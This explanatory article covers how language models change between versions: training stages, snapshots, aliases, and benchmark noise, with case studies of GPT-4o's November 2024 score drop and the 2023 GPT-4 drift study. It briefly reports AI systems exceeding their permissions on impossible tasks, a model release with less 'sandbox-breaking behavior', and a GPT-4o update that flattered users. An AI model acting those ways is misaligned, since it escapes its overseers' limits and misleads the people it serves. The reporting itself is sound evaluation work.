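# How AI models change between versions of the same family, and what that does to benchmark results

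## What is a model version, and what can change between two of them?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release these models in families that share a name, such as GPT-4 or Llama 3, and a new version often follows the last within months, sometimes weeks. To see whether the new version is better, the companies and outside researchers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

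Most scores go up from one version to the next, but some go down. OpenAI warned customers of this in a 2023 blog post, quoted in the developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. OpenAI said that most of its measures had improved but that the new model might do worse on some tasks, so customers could stay on the old one. To interpret these changes, a reader has to know what the provider changed, and a version's name reveals little about that.

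### From base model to product

In the first stage of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training, developers feed the network a very large body of text, and it learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet been trained to answer questions. Given the line "What is the capital of Italy?", it may continue with another quiz question, because, as the training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, one quiz question in the training text usually follows another.

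In pre-training, a provider can change the architecture (the size and layout of the network), the training text, or the date on which that text ends. Any of these changes produces a new base model with new weights. The February 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model yet and a step up in both pre-training and post-training.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. People write some of these answers and existing models write others, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account of how ChatGPT is updated. A provider that wants shorter answers, a warmer tone, or fewer bullet points can change the examples, which changes the resulting weights.

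The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of rankings to predict what people would prefer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also describes a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. For mathematics and code, a short program can do the scoring. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a program that extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it matches the correct one, and 0 if it doesn't or if the program can't parse the response.

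A commercial assistant learns from many such signals at once. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The choice of signals and the importance of each, the company says, shape the behaviour that training ends with. *SAVeR²* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, writes out a sum of this kind in full:

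R = R_sr + α₁R_nm + α₂R_c + α₃R_u

The last three terms score a response for lack of malice, for consistency and for usefulness, and the multipliers α₁, α₂ and α₃ set the weight of each. When the researchers weighted one term four times as heavily as the other two, training became unstable and the final scores were lower. Equal multipliers gave the best results on WildJailbreak and StrongReject, which test whether a model resists harmful requests. A provider can therefore change a model's safety scores by adjusting a few numbers in the training recipe, without changing the base model.

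Developers order the post-training steps differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models whose makers published the weights after each stage. OLMo 2 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then program-checked rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, followed by a last alignment stage, which trains the model to be helpful, honest and safe. Post-training can also produce several models that share an architecture and a pre-training run but have different weights. From one base model, OLMo 3 7B, the developers made a "Think" model for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" model for conversation, and "RL-Zero", which went through reinforcement learning without first being trained on example answers.

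After training, the provider builds the model into a product and can change what users get without changing the weights. It can edit the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message, as OpenAI did in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. For models that think in text before they answer, it can also set the reasoning effort, which is roughly how long they think. OpenAI's o3-pro has its own name and benchmark results, but it uses the same underlying model as o3 and thinks for longer. The provider can also send a request to a different model. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

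### Families, versions, snapshots and aliases

Model names correspond only loosely to these changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July 2026 with three members, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in ability and cost. GPT-6 Sol followed on 22 September as part of a new family, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a new version within that family, came one week later. A customer cannot tell from either version number whether OpenAI trained a new base model or put an existing one through more post-training.

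Developers who use a model through an API, the interface by which their software sends it requests, can usually choose a specific snapshot, which is a version that the provider fixes under a dated name and says it will not alter. For example, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` are two snapshots of GPT-4o, and OpenAI tells developers in its API reference that the same messages may work differently on them.

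An alias, by contrast, is a name that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to a recent ChatGPT model, and the company moved it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. A researcher who ran a benchmark on `chat-latest` in early July and again in late October tested two different versions, but the same name appears in both log files. Anthropic also used to move its aliases, typically within a week of a new snapshot, according to its *Models overview*.

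A model name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the snapshot `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes mistaking one for the other as a common misconception. According to the same page, the promise covers only the weights and configuration, which stay fixed for each name. The software around the model, including the safety filters and the code that picks each token, can change and occasionally makes a small difference to the output.

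People who use ChatGPT don't see snapshot names. GPT-4o was released there in May 2024, and a year later OpenAI wrote that it had since made five major updates to the model, with a focus on personality and helpfulness. For an update, the company tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into a single model and evaluates that model for launch. Each of the five updates involved new post-training, which changes the weights, so the name GPT-4o covered at least six different models in its first year, including the original.

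OpenAI's release notes give some idea of how much GPT-4o changed between updates that kept the same name. For the August 2024 update, OpenAI said it could not specify exactly how the answers differed, only that users tended to prefer them. The January 2025 update moved the end of the training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and made the model use more emoji. In March 2025 the next update reached developers through the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, with a dated version still some weeks away. A "GPT-4o score" from that spring could therefore come from the alias or from an older snapshot, and readers can't tell which unless the publisher gave the full name. OpenAI has continued to change models without renaming them, as in May 2026, when it changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API.

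### What benchmarks measure

MMLU, a general-knowledge test reported in most model announcements of the GPT-4 years, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and MATH has 5,000 math problems. Miller (2024) suggests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a benchmark's questions can be thought of as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of the skill that the whole pool would measure.

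Grading is simplest when a question has a right answer. A program compares the model's letter or number with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. But it marks a right answer wrong if the answer is in a form the program does not expect. Open-ended answers have no key, so people or another language model have to judge them. *SAVeR²* uses a model as its judge in training and gives it written criteria for both the reasoning and the final answer, because the scores are less accurate without these criteria.

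Most benchmarks test an ability, such as solving a problem, recalling a fact or finishing a task. Others test behaviour, meaning what the model tends to do when it could do several things. They may check whether it refuses dangerous requests, refuses harmless ones too, flatters the user, or makes up facts when it does not know them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ on both kinds of test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, according to OpenAI figures reported by InfoQ (2026). OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and counted how often they exceeded their permissions. Without the safeguards of the live product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

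A higher score on an ability test is better for everyone, but a behaviour score depends on someone's view of how a model should act. A behaviour score can also mislead on its own, because a model that refused every request would get full marks on a benchmark of harmful requests. Providers have also tested behaviour less thoroughly. OpenAI's pre-launch checks in early 2025 covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and malicious use, but it had no launch test for flattery when it released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

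Refusals can also lower a model's score on an ability test, because they count as failures. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model under two names, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks on a computer's command line, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic figures relayed by Vellum. The five-point gap comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards were triggered.

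### Chance in the score

The same model can give a right answer to a question on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. For each next token, the network computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns these numbers into probabilities and then draws a token at random in proportion to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard rule, in which T is a setting known as the temperature:

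P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a vocabulary has only two tokens, with z = 2 and z = 1, the model picks the token with the higher z 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. The share approaches 100% as T approaches 0. Chauvin and colleagues note that some randomness remains even then, because the z values shift slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling.

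Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise, because doing so can change the score itself. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly from one third to 1 across them. At a temperature of 1, it gets two thirds of them right on average. At 0, it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets a question right whenever that probability is above one half, which is the case for three quarters of them. The score rises by about eight points with the same weights. It is safer to leave the temperature alone, ask the model each question several times and average the results. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not accept a custom temperature.

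The other source of chance is the draw of questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's true level, is

sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side will contain the true level about 95% of the time. For a score of 84% on the 164 problems of HumanEval, the standard error is sqrt(0.84 × 0.16 / 164), or 2.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 78% to 90%. The same 84% on the 5,000 problems of MATH has a standard error of 0.5 points and an interval from 83% to 85%.

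The difference between two versions' scores includes the noise of both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If the next version scores 88% on HumanEval, the rise is 4 points with an interval from about −3.5 to +11.5, so it could well be noise. When testers have both versions' answers to the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which usually narrows the interval.

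The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Even on a large benchmark, a small gap between two models can be due to chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) tested every pair of models in a table of nine MMLU scores that Meta published with Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and the models' answers to each question might have shown whether some of those three gaps were real.

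## How did benchmark scores change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and between releases of GPT-4o?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o in May 2024, with further GPT-4o snapshots in August and November 2024. The company declined to describe GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders have to infer how its successors were built from announcements, prices and speeds. Benchmark scores mostly rose until August 2024, but some fell with the November snapshot, and a testing company concluded that OpenAI had probably released a smaller model under the same name.

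### What OpenAI said it changed

GPT-4 had already changed once without a change of name, between March and June 2023, and a well-known study that year compared the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo was a larger change. OpenAI announced that it could take in 128,000 tokens at a time, or more than 300 pages, compared with 8,000 or 32,000 tokens for GPT-4. Its knowledge ran to April 2023, and it was better at following exact instructions about format. Input tokens cost a third as much as GPT-4's and output tokens half as much. OpenAI explained the lower price only by saying that it had "optimized its performance", which could mean a smaller network, faster serving software or both.

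Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT handled spoken conversation with three models in sequence: one turned speech into text, GPT-4 answered in text, and another turned the answer back into speech. GPT-4 never received the speaker's tone or any background noise, and replies took 5.4 seconds on average. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) explains that the company trained GPT-4o as a single new network on text, images and sound together, and that it replied to speech in 0.32 seconds on average. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and did better in other languages, vision and audio.

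In the API, GPT-4o was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and cost half as much. OpenAI attributed this to two years of efficiency work on every part of its system, but didn't say whether GPT-4o was a smaller network. It also asked users to send in tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo was still better.

OpenAI has never published a family tree of these models. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project tries to reconstruct one. It treats GPT-4o as a separate base model, like the later GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, and calls its tree a best guess.

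### How a new design can move scores

When a network trains on text, images and sound together, all three adjust the same weights. This can improve text ability, since the model can learn related things from a photograph of a pulley and a paragraph about pulleys. It can also harm text ability, because an adjustment that improves speech recognition may disturb weights that the model uses for algebra. Microsoft avoided that risk with Phi-4-Multimodal, described in *Omni-Persona* (2026), by freezing a finished language model and attaching small trainable modules for images and sound, which left the text ability unchanged. OpenAI trained GPT-4o jointly, without that guarantee, so only testing could show whether its text scores had gone up or down.

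GPT-4o also had a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI showed its effect on a short greeting in 20 languages. The Gujarati version went from 145 tokens to 33, the Hindi from 90 to 31 and the English from 27 to 24. Because OpenAI also halved the price per token, the Hindi greeting cost about a sixth of what it had. With fewer tokens, more text fits into the model's input and the model needs fewer steps to write an answer, so a new tokenizer could raise scores in Hindi or Gujarati. It should matter much less on English tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, which documents two later open-weight models, names the tokenizer as o200k. Those models use an extended version with 201,088 different tokens.

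A provider can also make a model smaller, for example by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers. The small model runs faster and costs less, and it can learn much of how the large model solves problems, but it has fewer weights for storing facts.

GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released as a small model in July 2024, scored slightly below the first GPT-4o on programming but far below it on factual questions, as one would expect from a smaller network, whether or not OpenAI distilled it. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and scores, lists 87.2% for GPT-4o mini and 91.0% for GPT-4o on HumanEval's programming problems, and 9.5% and 39.0% on SimpleQA's short factual questions. SimpleQA scores also fall with model size in the GPT-4.1 family, from 41.6% for the full model to 16.8% for mini and 7.6% for nano.

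### The scores

OpenAI's table doesn't include the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so a comparison under equal conditions has to start with GPT-4 Turbo. All figures are percentages.

| Version | GPQA | MATH | SimpleQA | MMLU | HumanEval | MGSM | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Nov 2023 | 42.5 | 64.3 | – | 84.7 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Jan 2024 | 41.4 | 64.5 | – | 85.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 81.5 |
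| GPT-4 Turbo, Apr 2024 | 49.3 | 73.4 | 24.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49.9 | 76.6 | 39.0 | 87.2 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o, Aug 2024 | 53.1 | 75.9 | 40.1 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o, Nov 2024 | 46.0 | 68.5 | 38.8 | 85.7 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, Jul 2024 | 40.2 | 70.2 | 9.5 | 82.0 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 79.7 |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, on which experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. MGSM tests school mathematics in several languages. OpenAI gave the models a one-line system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") and had them reason step by step. Only the DROP prompts included worked examples. The default temperature in OpenAI's code is 0.5,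 according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models.

The largest gains on GPQA and MATH in the table came between the January and April 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which differed by 7.9 points on GPQA and 8.9 on MATH. The move to GPT-4o, which had a new network and a new tokenizer, added 3.2 points on MATH and less than one on MMLU, GPQA and MGSM. The MATH gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, because with 5,000 problems it amounts to 3.7 standard errors. The 2.8-point gain on HumanEval could easily be due to chance, because that benchmark has only 164 problems. These results fit well with OpenAI's description of GPT-4o as level with GPT-4 Turbo on English text.

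SimpleQA is the exception, with a rise of almost 15 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The model may have learned more facts, or it may answer more often when unsure. MGSM scores hardly changed, even though OpenAI advertised better results in other languages. However, they were around 90%, which left little room for improvement, and OpenAI regards MGSM as too easy for its newer models.

Epoch AI's figures can't be mixed with OpenAI's because they come from a different set-up. Epoch AI sends no system prompt, leaves the temperature at the API's default, and for most models runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and MATH Level 5, the hardest MATH problems, eight times. Its figures appear in *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and is not a percentage.

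| Version | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | MMLU | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Apr 2024 | 47 | 47 | 81 | 126 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49 | 51 | 84 | 128 |
| GPT-4o, Aug 2024 | 49 | 53 | 84 | 127 |
| GPT-4o, Nov 2024 | 48 | 50 | – | 129 |

Scores change little from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o in both tables. For the November snapshot of GPT-4o, OpenAI's scores drop by about seven points on GPQA and MATH. Epoch AI's scores drop by one point on GPQA and three on MATH, while its index rises by two.

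### The November 2024 release

OpenAI released the snapshot on 20 November. In the release notes, it promised more natural writing that better suited its audience and more thorough work with uploaded files, but it made no claim about mathematics or science.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, published its own results the next day. Digital Trends reported in *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) that GPT-4o's scores had fallen since the August version, from 51% to 39% on GPQA Diamond and from 78% to 69% on MATH. Its score on the company's overall quality index fell from 77 to 71, level with GPT-4o mini, while its output speed rose from about 80 to about 180 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis concluded that the new model was probably smaller. Because the price had not changed, the company advised developers not to move work to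 the new model without careful testing.

The fall on GPQA Diamond looks dramatic, but the test is short. If each version answered each of the 198 questions once, the standard error of the difference is

sqrt(0.51 × 0.49 / 198 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 198) = 0.050

or 5.0 percentage points. The fall of 12 points is then about 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22 points. Two equally good versions would differ by that much less than 2% of the time. So there probably was a fall, but its size is very uncertain.

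The calculation assumes one run per question, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states how often the company repeats each of its current tests but gives no number for the version of its index used in November 2024. The assumption is cautious, since repeating the test would narrow the interval.

OpenAI's own figures also show a fall in GPT-4o's GPQA score, from 53.1% to 46.0%. That is 7.1 points, or 1.4 standard errors on the same assumption. OpenAI evidently averaged several runs for at least one of these versions, because a single run over 198 questions cannot produce a score of 53.1%, where 105 right answers make 53.0% and 106 make 53.5%.

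MATH gives firmer evidence because it has more problems. The score OpenAI reported fell by 7.4 points, which is about eight standard errors if both versions were tested on all 5,000 problems. However, OpenAI notes that it switched to a 500-problem selection for models "on or after o1", and the November GPT-4o came out between the preview of o1 and the finished model, so it may have been tested on the smaller set. Even if only the November version was, the fall is still 3.4 standard errors. Coding scores stayed the same, at 90.2% on HumanEval and 71.4% on a benchmark from the coding tool Aider, according to Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, a critical blog post from the time.

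### Why the evaluators disagreed

Epoch AI has found larger discrepancies than this one. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 percentage points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

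A different prompt or temperature does not by itself explain the GPT-4o results, though. Each evaluator tested both the August and November versions in its own way, so a setting matters only if it affected one version more than the other, as temperature could. Artificial Analysis now uses a temperature of 0 for models that don't reason before answering, while OpenAI's code uses 0.5 and Epoch AI uses the API's default. If the old version slightly favours the right answer to a question and the new version slightly favours a wrong one, the new version loses the whole point at temperature 0, but only a fraction of a point on average at a higher temperature.

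Answer format could also affect scores. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers that aren't in the required format. Because of this rule, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Artificial Analysis currently tries a series of looser patterns if its first pattern doesn't find an answer. OpenAI had just retrained GPT-4o's writing style, and a version that phrases its conclusions differently can lose points under one grader but not another. No published comparison shows that this happened in November 2024.

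Chance may well explain part of the gap. When Epoch AI later ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. If the true fall in November was five or six points, Artificial Analysis could have measured a fall of 12 points and Epoch AI a fall of one without either making a mistake.

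Epoch AI's index is weaker evidence of an improvement than it looks. Epoch lists results for the November version on tests such as ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and Cybench (computer security), and lists results for the August version on SimpleBench and Video-MME, so the two index values probably rest on partly different tests. The two-point difference is also small on a scale where the best model now scores 173. On GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the November version did slightly worse than the August one.

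### Was the November model smaller?

The speed is the main evidence that it was. Artificial Analysis knew that OpenAI's models tend to run fast on launch day, when few customers have switched to them, but had not seen a doubling before. The speed also lasted. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from 2026, puts the snapshot at 150 tokens per second, so spare capacity at launch can't fully explain it. Newer chips or better serving software could, since both raise speed without changing the weights.

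The SimpleQA results suggest otherwise. OpenAI's small models do far worse on this test than the large ones released alongside them, yet the November snapshot scored 38.8%, only 1.3 points below the August one. It also got worse at mathematics, scoring below GPT-4o mini on MATH. This combination of scores does not look much like GPT-4o mini's. However, SimpleQA is not an exact measure of model size. GPT-4o scored much higher on it than GPT-4 Turbo while being faster and cheaper, so better training can make up for a smaller network.

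Coagulopath argued that GPT-4o had lost much of GPT-4's deep knowledge. For example, when asked about Ulio, a fan-made addition to the game *Age of Empires II*, the March 2023 GPT-4 gave the correct creator and year, while the November GPT-4o gave neither correctly. Such cases may well reflect a smaller network, but they are a handful of questions chosen by one person. They also compare GPT-4o with a model two generations older, so they don't show how GPT-4o changed between August and November.

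OpenAI has not disclosed the size of any of these models. The scores are consistent with either a moderately smaller network or the same network after post-training that favoured writing over problem-solving.

### What users preferred

People seemed to like the new version. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, it took back first place, as Neowin reported in *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024). Its rating was 1360, against 1285 for the first GPT-4o, according to Coagulopath. Ratings of this kind, known as Elo ratings, translate into an expected share of votes. For a lead of d points the share is

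1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which comes to 61% for a lead of 75. Coagulopath's figure of 70% is too high, since it would take a lead of about 147 points.

Some of that lead came from presentation. The Arena also publishes ratings that correct for style, and the new version's rating was about 50 points lower there, though it stayed first because its rivals' ratings fell too. Coagulopath took this as proof that OpenAI had trained the model to win votes at the expense of ability. The scores are compatible with that, but Arena voters mostly do not ask graduate-level physics questions, and an update can improve a model's writing and worsen its math even if nobody was trying to raise its Arena rating.

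The votes and the benchmark scores may also belong to different models. Neowin gave two API names for the new release, the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` and the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`. TestingCatalog's *macOS ChatGPT app updated alongside new OpenAI 4o model for creative writing* said that the version in ChatGPT was a different model from the snapshot. The prices fit this account. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted a few months later that the alias cost $5 per million input tokens and regular GPT-4o cost $2.50. If they were different models, the Arena rating may be for the one in ChatGPT, while OpenAI's falling scores are for the snapshot.

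In January 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT again. This time it reported gains on academic tests, namely GPQA, MATH and MMLU, but gave no figures.

### GPT-4o beside the models of 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available in the API at the time. By then, Artificial Analysis was also using the August 2024 snapshot to grade other models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. It replaced the snapshot with GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026.

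GPT-4o's scores are now far behind those of the best models. The highest GPQA Diamond score listed by Artificial Analysis is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, and the company dropped the test from its index in September 2026. In Epoch AI's records, the best score on MATH Level 5 is 98%, compared with 50% for the November GPT-4o, and the best on Humanity's Last Exam is 55%, compared with 3%. The widest gap is in the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The evaluation group METR put GPT-4 Turbo at six and a half minutes and the first GPT-4o at nine, while the longest time listed by Epoch AI is 17 hours and 25 minutes.

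## When a score falls after further training, has the model lost an ability?

A lower score does not necessarily mean the model has lost an ability, because a score depends both on what the model can do and on how it responds to a particular prompt. Post-training can change either. When GPT-4o's MATH score fell in November 2024, the model may have become worse at mathematics, or it may only have written out less of its working. In the best-documented case, a 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 snapshots, the largest falls came mostly from changed behaviour. Experiments on smaller models show that further training can also make a model much worse at other tasks, although part of that loss may be changed behaviour.

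### How a score can fall

Suppose that a model answers 95% of a benchmark's questions, declines the rest and gets 80% of its answers right. Its score is

share attempted × accuracy when attempted = 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions on a benchmark and gets 80% of those right, so its score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. After an update, it answers only 80% of the questions but gets 90% of those right. Its score falls to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, although its answers have become more reliable. On 1,000 questions, the number of right answers falls from 760 to 720 and the number of wrong ones from 190 to 80. A hospital might well prefer the new version, even though it would rank lower by score.

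Refusals reduce the share of questions attempted, and so does hedging if the grader gives no credit for "either B or C". Accuracy on the attempted questions can also fall without any loss of ability. The grader may mark right answers wrong because the model now writes them in a different format. The model may also write out less of its working. A language model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so it can split a long calculation into easy steps, but only if it writes the steps down.

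A change in the model's confidence can also change its score, even if it still ranks the answers in the same order. Suppose the old version gives the right answer to a question a probability of 40% and a wrong answer 60%. If post-training makes the model more certain of its first choice, these might become 10% and 90%. When answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, accuracy on this question would then drop from 40% to 10%. The same change raises the score on questions where the right answer was already the more likely one.

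The remaining possibility is real forgetting, in which training on one task disturbs weights that another task needs, and the model gets worse at the second task however a tester words the prompt. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behaviour in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, their reply to the GPT-4 comparison. A model that has a capability may or may not display it in response to a particular prompt.

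### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, using the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The revised study has eight tasks. GPT-4's score on one of them, visual puzzles, rose by about two points. The table shows the other seven results as percentages.

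| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Writing code that passes tests as returned | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Questions that require several facts from Wikipedia | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| Share of opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of sensitive questions answered | 21.0 | 5.0 |

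The code test had 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises and an automatic judge. The prompt asked for code only. In June, GPT-4 put a line of three backquotes before and after its code, which a chat window uses to display code neatly but which makes the judge reject it. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed everything except the code, GPT-4 passed 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June, a rise of 18 points instead of a fall of 42. With only 50 problems, that rise is about 1.9 standard errors, so GPT-4 may not have become better at programming, but it's very unlikely to have become much worse.

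Format also explains part of the jump on the Wikipedia questions. The researchers ran GPT-4 inside LangChain, a software framework that requires replies in a fixed format. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not use that format, so LangChain returned an error. Such a change in format can be small. In a separate test of simple instructions, GPT-4 was told to answer yes or no in square brackets. It did so 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because in June it capitalised the first letter.

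The happy-number task shows how a score can fall when a model writes out less of its reasoning. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers there are in a short interval and told the model to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote an average of 2,164 characters per answer. In June, it did not follow the instruction and averaged ten characters. Without the instruction, GPT-4 scored 27% on the same questions in March and 32% in June, so the March version's large lead with the instruction depended on the steps it wrote down.

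GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to "Yes", so the grader recorded the wrong answer. In June it reasoned first, and its score on the prime-number test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

### What the prime-number test measured

The result that made the study famous came from its first version. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers as prime or composite in March and 2.4% in June. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, although neither could tell primes from composites.

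Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They multiplied pairs of primes and left out any product with a factor below 30, so that a model could not identify a composite from its last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed. In the working they read, the March version listed the right numbers to divide by but declared the number prime without dividing by any of them.

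The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from the revised study, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composites to the 500 primes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this test, so always answering "prime" no longer earns a high score. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which confirmed the critics' account of it.

But the new composites were easy. The researchers drew them at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67.4% of those end in an even digit or a 5. Suppose that a model checks only the last digit and answers "prime" whenever that digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9. It gets every prime right and 67.4% of the composites, for a score of

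(100 + 67.4) / 2 = 83.7%

GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March. This doesn't prove that it used the shortcut, but it isn't evidence that it could do more. The score also fits what Narayanan and Kapoor found when they removed the easy composites.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou offer some evidence that the March version of GPT-4 did reason through its answers. They inspected eight randomly chosen March answers, judged the logic mostly sound and found the right conclusion in seven. When they asked GPT-4 about 19,997 again, it checked each division explicitly. The March version scored only 59.6% without the instruction to reason step by step, so the written steps clearly helped. But they may have done so mainly by leading the model to identify even numbers.

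The revision showed that GPT-4's code had not become worse and that the June version had stopped writing out its reasoning. It did not show that GPT-4 had ever been able to test large numbers for primality, so the prime-number result can't show that it lost that ability. The distinction may matter little to customers because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, software that depends on a model's old behaviour can break even if the ability is still there.

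### Alignment tax and calibration

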